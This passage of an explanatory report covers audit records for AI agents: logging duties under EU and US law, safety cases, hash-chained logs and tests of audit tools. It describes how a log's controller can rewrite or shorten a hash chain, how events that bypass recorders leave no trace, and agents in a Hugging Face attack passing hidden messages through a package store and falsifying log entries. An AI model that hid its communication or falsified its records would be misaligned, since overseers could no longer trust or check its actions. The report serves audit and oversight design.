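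In the survey, 22 per cent of respondents said that employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping began. Some changes were improvements, such as taking more care over customers' details, but 23 respondents reported that employees had resisted or evaded the record-keeping. One respondent said people edited data in bulk before an audit to make it meet their performance targets and changed it back afterwards, so an auditor who saw only that day's data would have found nothing wrong.

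Employees have some reason to be wary. Forty-seven per cent of respondents said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, while only 31 per cent mentioned legal or regulatory compliance. Pilots object to cockpit cameras partly for the same reason.

Chappidi and colleagues recruited 400 people with experience of software development through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They invited those who said they worked with algorithmic systems to the survey, until they had 100 responses from 21 countries. Most respondents had no more than five years' experience. A junior developer may not know why senior managers keep certain records, or whether a regulator has challenged them. Respondents also described their colleagues' behaviour from memory, and the researchers did not check these descriptions against the organisations' files.

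The survey is therefore good evidence that resistance happens in a range of industries, but its figure of 23 per cent is a weak estimate of how many organisations are affected. The true share could be higher, since people who evade record-keeping usually hide it. The share of respondents who said their organisation failed to record something it should, 15 per cent, may also be too low, because respondents could report only the gaps they had noticed.

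### Duties to log events

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Article 19 requires the company that provides such a system to keep the logs it controls, normally for at least six months, and Article 26 places the same duty on the organisation that uses the system.

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI in July 2026. According to Zhao, Article 12 now applies from 2 December 2027 to listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

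The six-month minimum for keeping logs would have been long enough for Anthropic's July 2026 review, which found breaches going back to April, but far too short for many sub-postmasters, who were still disputing Horizon's figures years later. An organisation that expects lawsuits would have to keep its logs for longer.

Like the United Nations rule for automated cars, Article 12 covers events, not people's reasons. If the gentamicin software were a high-risk system, its log would have to help investigators trace risky situations, but the doctor would not have to explain why she kept the standard dose. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises guidance for companies that run AI agents, which advises that software should write each entry when the event happens, not reconstruct it when the task ends. The recommended fields include the agent, the person who authorised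 it, the data it used and the operation it performed, but not a reason.

### Duties to explain why a developer went ahead

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, agree to send regulators a report on each of their most powerful models. The report must justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable, state when that justification would no longer hold, and describe how the company decided to proceed. It therefore records why the company decided to release the model, which even a complete log of the model's behaviour would not show. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

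California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large developers must publish their general approach to catastrophic risk, including how they use risk assessments to decide whether to release a model. They must also summarise the assessments for each new model. If they redact part of a published document, they must keep the full version for five years. The Act does not require them to state why they accepted the remaining risk of a particular model.

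In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a stricter rule on records. That version would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records until five years after they stopped offering the model. The governor signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

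None of these laws guarantees that the stated reasons are true or that the tests are sound. California took a partial step towards outside checks in September 2026, when its governor signed two bills that set up a framework for independent evaluations and audits of AI systems. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* notes that Congress had not yet passed a federal framework.

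Rules that focus on release can also take effect too late. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the Californian law and the EU code. Its risk assessments apply to models deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. Most of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released, so no release report would have existed yet.

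### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from older safety-critical industries.

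A report in the Chinese financial press, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's proposed procedure. After the training team writes its safety case, someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report with an independent estimate of the risk, to which the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. OpenAI would also store agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter and give auditors enough access to check the argument. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company would start a plan to pause the affected runs.

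A safety case records the developer's reasons before anyone knows the outcome, so an investigator could judge them with less hindsight bias. Writing one may also improve the decision, since people in the experiments that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed thought more carefully when they expected to face an audience whose views they did not know. Whoever writes the dissent report is such an audience, if they do not depend on the training team for promotion.

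A team also writes a safety case to get permission for something it wants to do. It may leave out doubts that the team discussed aloud, and the people who approve it work for the same company. An investigator would therefore want the dissent report, the replies and the leaders' decisions as well as the final argument.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that AI developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. As OpenAI worded it in September, the requirement applied to training runs, so it might not have covered the 7 July decision to resume the cybersecurity tests, which preceded the Hugging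 Face attack.

### What a hash chain can detect

Storing records so that nobody can secretly alter them is a separate engineering problem. Most designs use a *hash chain* like the one in the email agent's log, in which each entry's fingerprint, or *hash*, depends on its contents and on the fingerprint before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, also includes the entry's position in the log:

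fingerprint of entry n = H(fingerprint of entry n − 1, n, contents of entry n)

H is SHA-256, a standard function. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same SHA-256 fingerprint. This example uses a much weaker function to make the steps easier to follow. It starts from 0. For each entry, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number of letters in the entry, and keeps the last two digits. The final column shows the fingerprints recalculated after someone changes the third entry to "Reason: discussed with kidney specialist", which has 35 letters.

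| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Order: standard dose | 7 × 0 + 17 = 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 2. Alert: lower dose | 7 × 17 + 14 = 133 | 33 | 33 |
| 3. Reason: will review chart | 7 × 33 + 21 = 252 | 52 | 66 |
| 4. Order signed | 7 × 52 + 11 = 375 | 75 | 73 |

If the editor leaves the stored fingerprints alone, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 66 for the third entry but finds 52 in the log. If the editor replaces 52 with 66, the fourth fingerprint should be 73 but the log still holds 75. To hide the change, the editor has to recalculate every fingerprint from the third entry onwards.

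Someone who controls the whole log can do that. *BioFirewall* (2026), which screens AI-assisted genome designs for biological risks, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. It also points out that the start of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so if somebody deletes the last of four entries, the remaining three still pass every check.

If another organisation had noted that the log held four entries and ended in 75, an auditor would notice if the log was later rewritten or shortened. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes putting such fingerprints on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold copies of, and keeping the sensitive records inside the firm.

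Even an outside copy cannot reveal an event that was never logged. If a fault had kept a second alert out of this log, the four entries and their fingerprints would be the same. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that its design does not aim for completeness and protects only the events that reach the recorder.

*HANSARD* (2026) tries to make some omissions visible by placing separate recorders at five points, such as where an agent uses a tool or sends a message to another agent. Each recorder numbers the events it observes, so a lost entry leaves a gap, such as 1, 2, 4. An event that bypasses the recorder never gets a number, so it leaves no gap. The agents in the Hugging Face attack passed messages through a store of software packages, so a recorder on their normal message channel would have shown no gap. A recorder on their tools might have captured the messages, but it would have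 logged them as ordinary file operations.

*Hearsay* tested how much an independent record helps to detect omissions and fabrications. Zhao reports that a hash chain over the agent software's own log flagged none of the 28 that the researchers had inserted, while a log kept outside that software flagged all of them. The hash chain's failure is expected from its design, but it matters because in all sixteen agent frameworks that *Hearsay* examined, the software that ran the agent was the only writer of the record. Careful reading was a poor substitute for a second record, since the best reader noticed only half of the alterations.

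### Tests of audit designs

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that an auditor has to establish what an agent did, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. One missing detail can make this impossible. For example, a log may show that an agent queried a database but omit the query, so nobody can tell whether the agent asked for confidential data.

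Nian and colleagues used a security scan of six well-known open-source agent projects to find out how well existing software meets these needs. It produced 617 findings, of which 269 were critical. About 64 per cent concerned tools that accept whatever the language model sends them without checking it. Nian and colleagues present the scan as a proxy, not a count of failed audits. It is only indirect evidence about records because, although poor security may make logs untrustworthy, a secure system may keep no logs at all.

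One test measured the delay that recording adds during use. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it takes effect, checks it against a set of rules, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Across 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Language models usually take between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay adds less than 1 per cent to the wait. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls.

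Speed is therefore a weak reason not to record what agents do with their tools, but the test did not measure the cost of storing the records or paying people to read them. Aegis also records which agent made a call more reliably than it records the chain of people and agents who delegated the task.

For cases where the logs are missing, the researchers tested a hidden signal in the agents' writing. Each agent slightly favours certain words according to a secret key, and an auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a text. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly. In a harder test that removed all identifying information, it scored only 22 to 24 per cent at identifying agents, although competing methods scored no more than about 4 per cent.

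This recovery method works only if the agents embed the signal as they write, so it is another contemporaneous record, kept in the text instead of a log. It cannot recover an agent's reasons or show whether the agent followed a rule.

Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves and did not fully audit a working system. Other designs have had equally limited tests. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, reports that the tamper checks worked as designed in a trial version of the software's core, but leaves testing the full system with live agents to future work.

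### Turning a promise into something an auditor can check

Even with excellent records, an auditor needs a more precise claim to test than "our agent is safe." Zhao, who also worked on *Auditable Agents*, proposes that a company specify four things before anyone reads the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

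For the firm with the email agent, the promise that "a person approves every external email" becomes a narrower claim about external emails with attachments in March 2026. The policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the exact attachment before the agent sends anything. The agent's log, the approval server and the mail gateway provide separate records.

Zhao then sets three conditions for confirming such a claim:

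- Evidence from outside the agent's control must rule out unrecorded actions that broke the policy.
- Each approval must cover the details that matter, such as the recipient and the attachment.
- The auditor must check that the log is complete as well as unaltered.

Disproving the claim is easier. One email without an approval is enough, provided the approval server's log is complete.

The conditions follow from assumptions that may not hold in practice, for example that the outside records are accurate and that the company cannot alter them. Zhao invented the email records to teach the method and states, "We did not test the method." A proper test would plant known violations in complete records, delete some of the evidence, and count how often auditors reached the right verdict or correctly declined to give one.

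Even a successful audit would not show whether the agent's draft led the employee to send something he would otherwise have kept inside the firm.

### The costs of fuller records

Detailed records can take up a lot of space. Chappidi and colleagues cite research in which mobile apps generated gigabytes of audit data within minutes. Reading the records also takes computing power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Most companies could reduce both storage and computing by keeping full details only for actions with serious consequences, but they would have to choose those actions before knowing which ones an investigator will ask about.

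Privacy law can conflict with accountability because it generally requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion can destroy evidence that would protect the public. In a British case about police face recognition, the system deleted images of people it did not recognise, which protected their privacy but made it harder to check whether the system treated different groups fairly.

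*aiAuthZ* offers a partial remedy. It encrypts the sensitive contents of each entry and later erases them, but keeps their fingerprint and the outcome of the decision. The chain still passes its checks because it depends on the fingerprint, not the erased text. An investigator could prove that a decision took place but could no longer read what led to it. The fingerprint could also reveal a short answer. If a doctor chose from ten override reasons, anyone could compute ten fingerprints and see which one matched, unless the software had mixed in a random value and erased that too.

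Companies also worry about trade secrets. One survey respondent feared that leaked records would help competitors. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of all entries by default and lets the company reveal them one at a time. The company might withhold the most damaging entry, but the auditor would still see that an entry existed at that position and could ask a court or regulator to order its release.

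Encryption doesn't stop people from writing their records to satisfy an auditor. Chappidi and colleagues warn that staff may delay entries, describe events sympathetically or avoid tasks that leave a record. AI agents can behave similarly, as the falsified entries in some of the Hugging Face transcripts show. Survey respondents suggested explaining to people why the organisation needs the records, and the researchers suggest limiting how much it uses them to monitor staff.

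A hospital could follow this advice by keeping override reasons out of doctors' appraisals. It could also check a random sample of the reasons against its audit log. Doctors who knew about the checks would have more incentive to choose their reasons honestly, but they could also reasonably call the checks surveillance.
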